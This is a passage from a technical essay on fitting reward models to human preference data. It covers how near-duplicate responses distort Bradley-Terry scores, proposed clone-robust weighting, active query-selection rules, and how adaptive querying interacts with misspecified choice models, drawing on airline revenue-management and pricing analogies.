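The reason lies in what the Bradley-Terry model matches when it can't fit every pair. Let $p(y\succ z)$ be the probability that a random rater prefers $y$ to $z$, and let $q(z)$ be how often response $z$ comes up as an opponent. Suppose the data are unlimited and every response has its own free score. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

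$$\sum_z q(z)\,p(y\succ z)=\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the average win rate of $y$. The right side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and it rises with $r(y)$. So the response with the higher average win rate always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues point out that ranking responses by average win rate is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule long known to be sensitive to duplicate candidates.

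If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the mix of opponents doesn't affect how responses are ranked, because a better response does better against every opponent. If the model is misspecified, the fitted scores depend on how often each response appears, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves in general. When a language model phrases one answer in many ways, these near-duplicates make that answer a more common opponent, which raises the score of any response that beats it.

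In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, 40% of raters rank three responses $a \succ b \succ c$, 30% rank them $c \succ a \succ b$, and 30% rank them $b \succ c \succ a$. Each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with scores of $\ln 100$, $\ln 10$ and 0, from first choice to last. Across the population, $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time. The researchers then add an exact copy of $c$, and every pair comes up equally often.

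| Response | Average win rate, three responses | Average win rate with a copy of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| $b$ | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| $c$ | 0.47 | 0.48 |

A response counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself. Response $b$ does well against $c$, so the copy of $c$ helps $b$ and hurts $a$. The fitted score of $a$ falls from about 0.12 above $b$'s to about 0.10 below it, although raters still prefer $a$ to $b$ 64% of the time.

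The reversal is a problem even if this population has no right answer, since each response loses to another, because the winner depends on how many versions of $c$ the language model happened to produce. A reversal can also happen without such a cycle. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ 55% of the time and $c$ 65% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 72% of the time. Then $a$ should come first because it beats both of the others. The reward model does rank it first with these three responses, but adding one copy of $c$ puts $b$ ahead.

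### Counting near-duplicates as one

Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a response that is close enough to an existing one has little effect on the scores. For any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta>0$, there must be a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one moves no existing score by more than $\delta$ and leaves the scores of the two near-duplicates within $\delta$ of each other. The definition assumes enough data for observed win rates to equal the true ones. Standard fitting does not meet it, as the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ shows. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but language models rarely repeat a long response word for word. If the developer also merged near-duplicates, responses just outside the cutoff would still count in full.

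Their alternative, the weighted likelihood, gives each response $x$ a weight $w(x)$ according to how unusual it is. The scores then minimise

$$-\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x\succ y)\ln\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2,$$

where the last term keeps the scores from growing without limit. To find the weights, the developer represents each response as a point, using an embedding (a list of numbers from a language model that places similar texts near each other). The developer also chooses a region $\mathcal{S}$ to stand for all possible responses. The weight of a response is the fraction of $\mathcal{S}$ that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data.

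For instance, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the unit square, with responses at the corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate at $(0.9,1)$ takes most of the weight from the response at $(1,1)$. The three original weights become 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the new response gets 0.395. The two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the original had alone.

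The weighted scores rank responses by their average win rate, with each opponent counted according to its weight. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ each start with a weight of one third, and $c$ splits its weight equally with its copy, the average win rates return to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted likelihood is robust to approximate clones if every rater's liking for a response changes only gradually with the response's position in the embedding.

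An experiment with descriptions of Paris tested the method. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of rater whose rankings followed the pattern in the example, with romance as $a$, art as $b$ and food as $c$. There were two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, and the second also included descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-duplicate of food. A neural network trained in the standard way gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted likelihood, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same across the two datasets.

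As with the PaLM 2 experiment, the conditions were chosen to produce a reversal. Procaccia and colleagues say that descriptions of Paris written without a set topic might not fall into such distinct groups, and that they don't know how common harmful near-duplicates are. Each description also appeared in only one comparison, whereas the proof requires many comparisons of every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has enough data.

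### What the repair depends on

The weights are only as good as the measure of similarity. "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize" differ by one word and might lie close together in an embedding, yet raters who know the answer would treat them very differently. The weighted likelihood could then discount a correct response because a wrong one resembles it. It could also fail to discount responses that look different but appeal to the same raters for the same reason. Formatting and wording mattered more than meaning in the Arena votes, so an embedding built to capture meaning may be poor at identifying which responses appeal to the same raters. Halpern and colleagues note that the method replaces the task of detecting duplicates with the task of specifying when responses count as close.

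The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ also matters. In the Paris experiment, $\mathcal{S}$ was a cube in the high-dimensional embedding space, and almost none of that cube corresponds to text that anyone would write. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with other choices, but only in that experiment.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that this scheme can give almost identical items very different weights, such as the 0.025 and 0.395 above. The weights also jump when near-duplicates become exact duplicates. If the newcomer moves to within 0.01 of the corner, the original's weight falls to 0.0025, but if the two coincide, each gets 0.1875. With unlimited data this hardly affects the scores, because it makes little difference which near-duplicate gets the weight. With few comparisons, the scheme nearly discards the raters' judgments of one response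 and relies on those of its neighbour.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer, whose main aim is to weight benchmark tasks, propose a different rule. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each item and divide every point equally among the balls that cover it. Near-identical items have near-identical balls and so get similar weights, and regions far from every item no longer count. The rule requires choosing a radius instead of $\mathcal{S}$, and it still needs a distance measure.

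The weighted likelihood also doesn't address the failure that Xu and colleagues found. It weights comparisons between pairs, but their failure occurs within a single menu, where the majority splits its choices between two type 1 responses. If every query shows the same two type 1 responses and one type 2 response, reweighting the queries leaves the shares at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

Stable scores can also be inaccurate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when raters disagree, no method can reliably recover their average score from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. For example, two different populations could produce votes in which $a$ beats $b$ a third of the time. In one, every rater scores $b$ higher by 0.69. In the other, half the raters score $b$ higher by 6.9 and the other half score it lower by 0.69, so its average lead is 3.1.

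Another approach replaces the single score per response with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. For the population above, it gives $a$ and $c$ about 42% each and $b$ 15%. Adding an exact copy of $c$ would only divide $c$'s 42% between the two. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard training switched from the majority's favourite to another option when a third option was added, while the maximal lottery stayed with the favourite. However, Halpern and colleagues note that even a near-duplicate arbitrarily close to the original can change a maximal lottery.

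## How do active methods pick the next query?

Active methods fit the reward model to the answers so far, estimate how informative each candidate query would be, send the best query or batch to raters, and repeat. They differ mainly in how they measure informativeness. Nearly all assume that raters choose according to a logit model.

### The information in a menu

The mathematics is simplest when the reward is linear. A language model turns each response, with its prompt, into a $d$-dimensional embedding, the feature vector $\phi_i$. The response's score is $r_i=\theta^\top\phi_i$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. A developer can build such a reward model by freezing the language model and training only a final layer. Raters' answers then have to determine $d$ weights.

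The loss from one pick, $-\ln P(i\mid S)$, is

$$\ln\sum_{k\in S}e^{\theta^\top\phi_k}-\theta^\top\phi_i.$$

The more sharply this loss curves as $\theta$ changes, the more tightly the answer constrains $\theta$. Differentiating twice removes the second term and leaves the Fisher information of the menu, which Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, use to choose queries:

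$$I(S)=\sum_{i\in S}p_i\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top-\bar\phi\,\bar\phi^\top,\qquad \bar\phi=\sum_{i\in S}p_i\phi_i,$$

where $p_i=P(i\mid S)$. This is the covariance matrix of the picked response's features, so a menu teaches more when the pick could land on responses with very different features. The formula doesn't contain the rater's actual pick, so a developer can compute it before asking.

It relies on the logit in two ways. The probabilities $p_i$ come from the logit formula, and the curvature equals the information only if the $p_i$ are the true choice probabilities.

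For a pair in which the first response wins with probability $p$, the formula reduces to

$$I=p(1-p)\,(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top.$$

Suppose there is only one feature, the amount of detail, and its weight is 1. The information is then a single number.

| Detail of each response | Predicted shares | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 48%, 52% | 0.0025 |
| 0 and 1 | 27%, 73% | 0.20 |
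| 0 and 2 | 12%, 88% | 0.42 |
| 0 and 4 | 2%, 98% | 0.28 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.42 |
| 0, 2 and 2 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 0.24 |

Raters split almost evenly between the near-duplicates in the first row, but their picks give almost no information about the weight because the responses barely differ in detail. Among pairs, the information peaks at a score gap of about 2.4, where the favourite wins 92% of the time, and falls at larger gaps because the answer becomes too predictable.

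In the last row, adding a copy of the more detailed response cuts the information from 0.42 to 0.24. This loss comes from the logit, which treats the copy like the blue bus and lowers the plain response's predicted share from 12% to 6%.

### From information to error

The developer fits $\theta$ to the recorded picks with the logit, usually adding a small penalty on large weights. The estimate's covariance is roughly $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the sum of $I(S)$ over all queries so far. For two responses whose features differ by $z$, the predicted score gap has a standard error of about $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. Schacht and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the mean squared error is at most a constant times the inverse information. If the logit is misspecified, the estimate depends on which queries were asked, as in the bus example, and $H^{-1}$ no longer describes its error.

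The information also depends on the weights that the developer is trying to learn, so most methods use the current estimate. Schacht and colleagues instead replace every choice probability with $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses on the menu. For pairs, this is the average probability before any answers are collected, and they consider it reasonable for larger menus if the responses are diverse. The shortcut lets a developer plan every query in advance, but it doesn't account for how predictable an answer is. In the example above, it would give the pair with detail 0 and 4 an information value of 4.0 instead of 0.28.

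A reward model has no fixed feature vectors when all its layers are being trained, so methods that use $H$ treat the reward as approximately linear near the current estimate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is.

### Rules that disagree about the next query

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, with estimated weights of 0.2 and 2.2. Earlier queries supplied information of 10 about detail and 1 about warmth, so $H$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. The developer can ask about one of three pairs.

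| Difference between the responses | Predicted share of the favourite | Increase in $\det H$ | Two standard errors minus predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in detail | 50.5% | 0.025% | 0.04 |
| 1 in detail | 55% | 2.5% | 0.43 |
| 1 in warmth | 90% | 9.0% | −0.20 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted shares are closest to even, which here is the pair of near-duplicates. It takes little compute because it needs only the current scores, but it doesn't account for how much the responses differ or how much the developer already knows about that difference.

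D-optimal design picks the query that most increases the determinant of $H$. The plausible values of $\theta$ form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, so a larger determinant means less uncertainty overall. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by

$$1+p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z.$$

The rule therefore favours pairs whose responses differ in ways that earlier queries covered poorly. It picks the warmth pair, even though the developer is already fairly sure which response raters would choose.

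Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this wastes queries if the goal is to learn which response wins each pair. Their greedy rule puts a confidence interval around each predicted gap and asks about the pair whose interval would have to shrink most before it excluded zero. The required shrinkage is the interval's half-width minus the size of the predicted gap. The last column of the table shows this amount, using two standard errors as the half-width. The rule picks the pair that differs by 1 in detail, since the warmth pair's interval already excludes zero.

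The greedy rule can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose each of $d$ pairs tests its own feature, and the score gap is 1 in all of them except one, where it is $\varepsilon$. Learning the sign of a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers. A rule based only on the width of the intervals spreads its queries almost evenly, so it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers to learn the sign of the small gap. The greedy rule stops querying each pair once its sign is clear, so it needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the width-based rule needs 10,000 answers and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

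Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a linear reward on frozen features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, added 50 comparisons at a time, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The greedy rule predicted held-out judgments more accurately than random selection and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with the greedy rule by the end.

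They also used the fitted rewards to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models served as judges and, on average, favoured the greedy rule's choices at all three labelling budgets, although some confidence intervals included no difference.

Uncertainty sampling did much worse in a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features. Forty of the pairs had small score gaps, and nearly all of those differed in the same way, so the rule kept selecting them and the labels gave little information about other differences. In the same simulation, Zhao and Jun's second, more elaborate rule beat random selection and the other four rules at both label budgets, about 10,000 and 20,000.

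That second rule has a guarantee, but the confidence intervals behind it hold only if the choice of queries did not depend on earlier answers. The version of the algorithm with the proof therefore puts all of its selected queries to raters again at the end and fits the final reward only to the fresh answers. The proof also assumes that a single $\theta$ generates every rater's answers through a known formula, normally the logit.

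### Searching among trillions of menus

A computer can score every pair of responses when there are 100 responses, because they form only 4,950 pairs. They form about 17 trillion menus of ten, which is too many to score one by one. Two papers from 2024 developed D-optimal design for such menus, where raters rank the whole menu.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) computed how often to show each menu in a fixed collection. They proved that the frequencies that maximise the determinant also minimise the worst-case uncertainty over all the menus. With $d$ features, at most $d(d+1)/2$ menus need to be shown, or 5,050 for 100 features, however large the collection is.

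They also gave an example where random selection does badly. If only one menu in a collection of $L$ says anything about some feature, random selection shows that menu once in $L$ queries, and the error grows with $L$. The optimal design shows it often enough that the error doesn't depend on $L$. (Raters in this example score each response, but the same problem arises with comparisons.)

The collection must still be small enough to list. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, used the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956, in a version that avoids listing every menu:

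1. Start with a few menus, each with some probability of being shown, and compute the average information matrix $V$.
2. For every pair of responses, compute $z^\top V^{-1}z$, the current uncertainty about that pair.
3. Score a menu by adding up the uncertainties of its pairs. A menu of ten has 45.
4. Find the menu with the highest score and move some probability to it from the others, choosing the amount that increases $\det V$ most.
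5. Update $V$ and return to step 2.

Each round adds at most one menu, so the final plan stays short. But step 4 of the standard method has to search all 17 trillion menus. Thekumparampil and colleagues instead searched a new random sample of up to 100,000 menus in each round. In theory, this could multiply the number of rounds by about 170 million in the worst case, but they saw no such slowdown. With menus of three from 100 responses, 1,000 rounds took 27 minutes on a large server, and about 100 rounds were usually enough.

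The resulting plans put fewer pairs in the wrong order than random menus did. The main tests used three question-answering datasets with rankings the researchers generated from a logit, so the choice model was correct by construction. The plans also did better than random menus with recorded rankings from two of the datasets. Their matrix $V$ leaves out the choice probabilities, so, like the $1/K$ shortcut, it does not account for how predictable an answer is.

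Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They gave every candidate pair a weight between 0 and 1, optimised the weights with Frank-Wolfe, kept the pairs with the largest weights, and then tried swaps. They used the full Bradley-Terry information, including $p(1-p)$, and weighted errors in $\theta$ by how much they would change the trained language model. On Arena data, their design had 29.1% lower regret (the loss from training on an imperfect reward) than a similar design that did not allow for bias in model judges. This figure does not measure the gain over random selection.

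### How much more a larger menu teaches

Under the logit, a pick from a large menu says something about every pair on it. The information formula can be rewritten as

$$I(S)=\sum_{i<k}p_i\,p_k\,(\phi_i-\phi_k)(\phi_i-\phi_k)^\top.$$

If all $K$ responses have equal scores, every product $p_ip_k$ is $1/K^2$, and one pick from the whole menu carries $2(K-1)/K$ times as much information as a comparison between two of its responses drawn at random. A pick from four responses is therefore worth 1.5 such comparisons, and the ratio stays below 2 for a menu of any size. A full ranking is worth more, at 3.8 comparisons for four responses and 12.3 for nine. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but it is worth far fewer than 36 comparisons because the pairs are not independent.

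Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that larger menus reduce the number of queries needed when raters give full rankings. Their method starts with the most informative pair and keeps adding the response that most raises the menu's average uncertainty, until the menu is full or no addition helps. After $T$ queries, the response that the fitted reward ranks first falls short of the best one by at most about

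$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

on average, apart from logarithms and a term that fades faster as $T$ grows. Showing four responses instead of two therefore halves the number of queries needed for the same guarantee. In earlier analyses, the guarantees failed to improve with larger menus and sometimes got worse. Lee and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, which leaves open whether the benefit of larger menus could be greater still.

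This result relies on the logit more than a method for pairs does. It assumes the Plackett-Luce model, in which a rater picks a favourite from the whole menu, then a favourite from what remains, and so on, following the same logit each time. This requires independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that removing the favourite leaves the odds among the other responses unchanged. If IIA fails, the later places in a ranking may not reflect the same scores as the first.

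The experiments could not test this assumption because Lee and colleagues generated the rankings with Plackett-Luce, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They took 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets, and performance improved with menu size on both, as the theory predicts when its assumptions hold. The theory covers only the number of queries, not the extra time that a larger menu takes.

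### Active against random selection in training

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model. Two studies from 2026 trained language models on actively selected pairs and reached opposite conclusions.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to each prompt with 30 open-weight models and had a large language model judge one pair per prompt. An ensemble of small networks predicted each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. The two best rules for choosing the pair selected responses with a large gap in quality. One draws two plausible reward functions at random and pairs the best response under the first with the worst under the second. The other picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, using the Bradley-Terry model to turn score gaps into win probabilities.

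Training on these pairs matched or beat training on pairs chosen by non-adaptive methods, while using as little as one-sixth as much annotated data. Both rules also beat a rule that picked the pair with the most uncertain outcome. A pair can therefore be useful for training even if another pair would provide more information about the reward.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the language model keeps generating new responses and trains on judgments of them. The active rule chose the prompts on which the model's own responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's probabilities. Each method was run with three random seeds, using 10,000 examples and 625 training steps per run. The table gives some of the win rates against the model before this training, with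 standard deviations across seeds.

| Task and judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
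| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |

Random selection had a higher average than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It was also faster, taking 9 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 181 seconds for active selection.

Win rates can mislead when the judge is weak. In one run, Gemma-2B eventually gave empty responses to all 16 test prompts while its win rate rose above 70%, so Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B with random selection lost an average of 10 points under the Beaver judge and 12 under DeBERTa because some runs collapsed. Active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable, but their results on the instruction task support this less well. Under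 DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random selection. Under Skywork, Gemma-2B lost between 9 and 10 points with either method.

Both studies favoured pairs with large predicted gaps, so this preference alone cannot explain why their results differ. The pool of responses probably matters. Thirty models of different sizes and families produce responses of widely varying quality, and random selection often misses the most useful contrasts. Samples from one model are more alike, so careful selection gains less. The active rule that Oh and colleagues tested also lacked an estimate of reward uncertainty, and that estimate is central to D-optimal design and the greedy rule. Their results are evidence against that rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, more than against methods based on Fisher information.

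## Does adaptive querying make a wrong choice model more harmful?

Adaptive querying can make a wrong choice model more harmful. When no set of scores fits raters' choices exactly, the fitted scores depend on which menus raters saw, and an adaptive rule uses those scores to select the next menus. An early error can therefore lead the rule to keep selecting the menus that caused it. The same feedback can also correct an error, and simulations with misspecified models have shown both effects.

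### What a misspecified model converges to

Let $q(S)$ be the share of queries that use menu $S$, $p(i\mid S)$ the true probability that a rater picks $i$ from it, and $P_\theta(i\mid S)$ the model's prediction with parameters $\theta$. Fitting minimises the average of $-\ln P_\theta$ over the recorded picks. With unlimited data, that average becomes

$$\sum_S q(S)\sum_{i\in S}p(i\mid S)\,\ln\frac{1}{P_\theta(i\mid S)}.$$

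Part of this sum comes from the raters' own unpredictability, which no choice of $\theta$ can reduce. The rest is a weighted average of divergences between true and predicted choices, and the parameters that minimise it are the best-fitting value:

$$\theta^*(q)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_S q(S)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid S)\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{P_i}.$$

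If the model is correct, some $\theta$ makes every divergence zero, and this $\theta$ is optimal whatever the weights $q(S)$ are. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) make this point for the Bradley-Terry model in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*. A developer with a correct model can use any queries that distinguish the responses, because the choice of queries affects only how quickly the estimated scores converge.

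If the model is wrong, the weights decide where it will be wrong. It fits the common menus well and the rare ones badly.

With adaptive querying, the proportions also depend on the scores. Write $q_\theta$ for the mix of menus that the rule asks when the scores are $\theta$. If the process settles down, it must settle where

$$\theta=\theta^*(q_\theta),$$

meaning that the scores lead to a mix of queries that leads back to the same scores. This equation can have more than one solution.

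### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

In this example with invented numbers, 60% of raters prefer type A responses to type B, and 40% prefer type B. Every query shows either the pair {A, B} or the menu {A, A′, A″, B}, where the three A responses are near-duplicates with the same reward. As before, near-duplicates only split the majority's picks, so type A gets 60% of all picks in both cases.

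The model has one number to learn, the gap $g$ between the reward of A and the reward of B. If pairs make up a share $s$ of the queries, the best-fitting gap makes the predicted share of type A picks equal the true one:

$$s\,\frac{e^g}{1+e^g}+(1-s)\,\frac{3e^g}{1+3e^g}=0.6.$$

A menu's information about $g$ is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted share of type A on that menu. A greedy rule selects the menu with more information.

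| Pairs among queries so far | Fitted gap $g$ | Information, pair | Information, menu of four | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $\ln 1.5=0.41$ | 0.24 | 0.15 | Pair |
| 60% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Pair |
| 50% | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Pair |
| 13% | −0.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 | Tie |
| 0% | $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ | 0.22 | 0.24 | Menu of four |

The fitted order is wrong whenever pairs make up less than 60% of the queries. If the developer starts with only menus of four, the gap is −0.69, so the menu of four looks more informative and the rule keeps selecting it. If the developer starts with pairs, the gap is 0.41 and the rule keeps selecting pairs.

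The model also appears to fit perfectly in both cases. With a gap of −0.69, it predicts 20% for each A response and 40% for B, which matches how often raters choose each one from the menu of four. Testing the model on held-out picks from the same kind of query would therefore not reveal the error. The error shows up only on pairs, where the model predicts that A wins 33% of the time when it wins 60%.

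But the greedy rule gets stuck on menus of four only if they make up more than about 87% of the early queries. Suppose instead that the first batch is half pairs and half menus of four. Random selection in the same proportions would leave the gap at −0.11 permanently, with B wrongly ahead. The greedy rule switches to pairs, and as they accumulate, the gap rises towards 0.41, which corrects the error.

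Whether the greedy rule gets stuck also depends on the size of the majority. If more than about 63% of raters prefer type A, the rule leaves the menu of four even when all the earlier queries used it. Using only menus of four reverses the order for any majority below 75%, so for majorities between about 63% and 75% the rule moves off the misleading menu by itself. The example has only two menus and one parameter, so it can't show how often a real system would get stuck.

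### How airlines trained themselves to sell cheap seats

This kind of feedback also occurs in airline revenue management. An airline that sells the same seats at a high and a low fare has to decide how many to hold back from low-fare customers. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens if the airline estimates high-fare demand from past high-fare sales and ignores that some customers buy the expensive ticket only when the cheap one is sold out. Offering more cheap seats lowers high-fare sales. The airline interprets this as weak demand and holds back fewer seats on the next flight, which lowers high-fare sales again.

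Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example in a shorter paper of the same title. A plane has 100 seats, with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers want only the low fare, 50 will take either but prefer the low one, and 50 want only the high fare. They arrive in that order. The airline's model includes only two kinds of customer, 75 for each fare.

The airline uses Littlewood's rule, a standard formula from 1972. A protected seat is worth keeping if the chance of selling it at the high fare is at least $0.7/1$, so the rule protects a number of seats equal to the 30th percentile of high-fare demand. With the airline's initial model, the rule protects 70 seats, but the best number is 95. Updating the model makes the result far worse. In ten simulated runs that started with 100 protected seats, the number spiralled down to the worst possible level.

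With no protected seats, expected revenue is about 71, compared with about 97 at the best protection level. Once the airline protects no seats, it also keeps protecting none. On average, 100 customers will take a cheap ticket, so they fill the plane about half the time. On those flights the airline sells no high-fare tickets, so the 30th percentile of its high-fare sales is zero, and Littlewood's rule sets the protection level at zero.

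Part of the decline in this example happens because sales measure demand poorly. Once the cheap tickets run out, only the protected seats remain, so high-fare sales can hardly exceed the number of protected seats, however high demand is. Counting the customers who were turned away would not fully fix this, because the number of flexible customers looking for a high-fare ticket still depends on when the cheap ones ran out.

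A better model may not be enough to stop the spiral either. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis, simulated a version of the seat rule that allows for customers switching between fares. The spiral weakened but did not disappear.

### A wrong model that finds the right price

The opposite result comes from a seller who sets one price. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, study a seller who doesn't know how demand $\lambda(p)$ depends on the price $p$ and assumes that it is a straight line, $\alpha-\beta p$. The seller repeats three steps:

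1. Charge the price that currently looks best, then a slightly different one, each for a number of periods.
2. Fit a line to the sales at those two prices.
3. Move to the price that would maximise revenue if the line were correct, $\alpha/(2\beta)$.

Besbes and Zeevi prove that the price converges to the true optimum for many demand curves that are not lines. To see why, ignore the noise and suppose that the price settles at $\tilde p$. As the two test prices draw together, the fitted line becomes the tangent to the demand curve at $\tilde p$, so $\beta=-\lambda'(\tilde p)$ and $\alpha=\lambda(\tilde p)+\beta\tilde p$. Putting these into $\tilde p=\alpha/(2\beta)$ gives

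$$\lambda(\tilde p)+\tilde p\,\lambda'(\tilde p)=0,$$

which is the condition for maximising the true revenue $p\lambda(p)$. The line can be badly wrong about distant prices, but its height and slope are right at $\tilde p$, and the optimum depends on nothing else.

The proof requires that the demand curve not bend too sharply. Exponential demand always qualifies, and logit demand qualifies if fewer than three quarters of customers buy at every allowed price. Under these conditions, the revenue lost over $T$ periods grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. No method can beat that rate even when demand really is linear.

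Simulations gave similar results. In one setting, the linear method earned 95% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods when demand was linear or logit, and 96% when it was exponential. The misspecified cases did worse when there was more noise and the price experiments were smaller. Revenue then fell to 80% of the best possible for logit demand, compared with 91% for linear demand.

Besbes and Zeevi also found two ways this result can fail. The first is giving the model too few free parameters. If the seller fixes the intercept $\alpha$ and learns only the slope, the price can settle only where demand equals $\alpha/2$, which is usually not the optimum. For example, if true demand is $e^{-0.5p}$ and the seller fixes $\alpha$ at 1, the price settles at 1.39 when the best price is 2, and the seller loses about 6% of revenue. Besbes and Zeevi compare this convergence to a wrong price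 with the spiral-down effect. With some other demand curves, the price never settles, and a seller might conclude that the market keeps changing when only the fitted model does.

The second is to keep old data. They simulated the same demand curve with a starting price of 4.5. When the seller fitted each new line only to the latest sales, the prices after 10,000 periods clustered around the optimum of 2. When the seller used all past sales, the prices varied less but clustered around 2.75, because the early sales at high prices still affected the fitted line. Pooling doesn't always fail, since the revenue figures above come from a version that pools all past sales and starts from a price of 1.

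### Why the airline fails and the price-setter succeeds

The price-setter needs to know the level and slope of demand at one price, and its model has two parameters to fit them. The airline's model treats high-fare demand as a fixed distribution, so it has no parameter to represent how that demand would change if the airline protected more seats. In the example with near-duplicates, the reward model has to fit two menus with a single gap, but the first menu requires a gap of 0.41 and the second requires −0.69.

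The reason the data concentrates in one place also matters. The price-setter collects data near the price that currently looks best, which is also where the model has to be accurate. A greedy rule for raters collects data on the menus that are most informative according to the model, and these need not match the comparisons for which the developer will later use the scores.

A developer could copy the price-setter by comparing mainly responses that the current language model produces, as many already do, and by giving old batches less weight. This could help with errors that depend on which responses raters see, such as modeling the reward as linear in features when the true one is not. It would not help with an error caused by the number of near-duplicates on the menu, since menus of new responses can contain near-duplicates as easily as menus of old ones. For that error, collecting data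 near the intended use means using menus on which the odds measure what the developer wants, which are pairs in the example.

### Simulations with deliberate misspecification

An early test came from research on moral judgments. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who chose between pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. The learning algorithm treated a case's value as a weighted sum of its 3 to 15 features. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, chosen either at random or by one of two active methods. Keswani and colleagues then made the weighted-sum assumption false in three ways and measured how many of 1,000 new choices the algorithm predicted correctly, averaging over 50 simulated people.

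- Some people followed a short decision tree, for example giving priority to anyone over 50 without caring about the exact age. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. With many features, the better active method had a marginal advantage after 30 questions.
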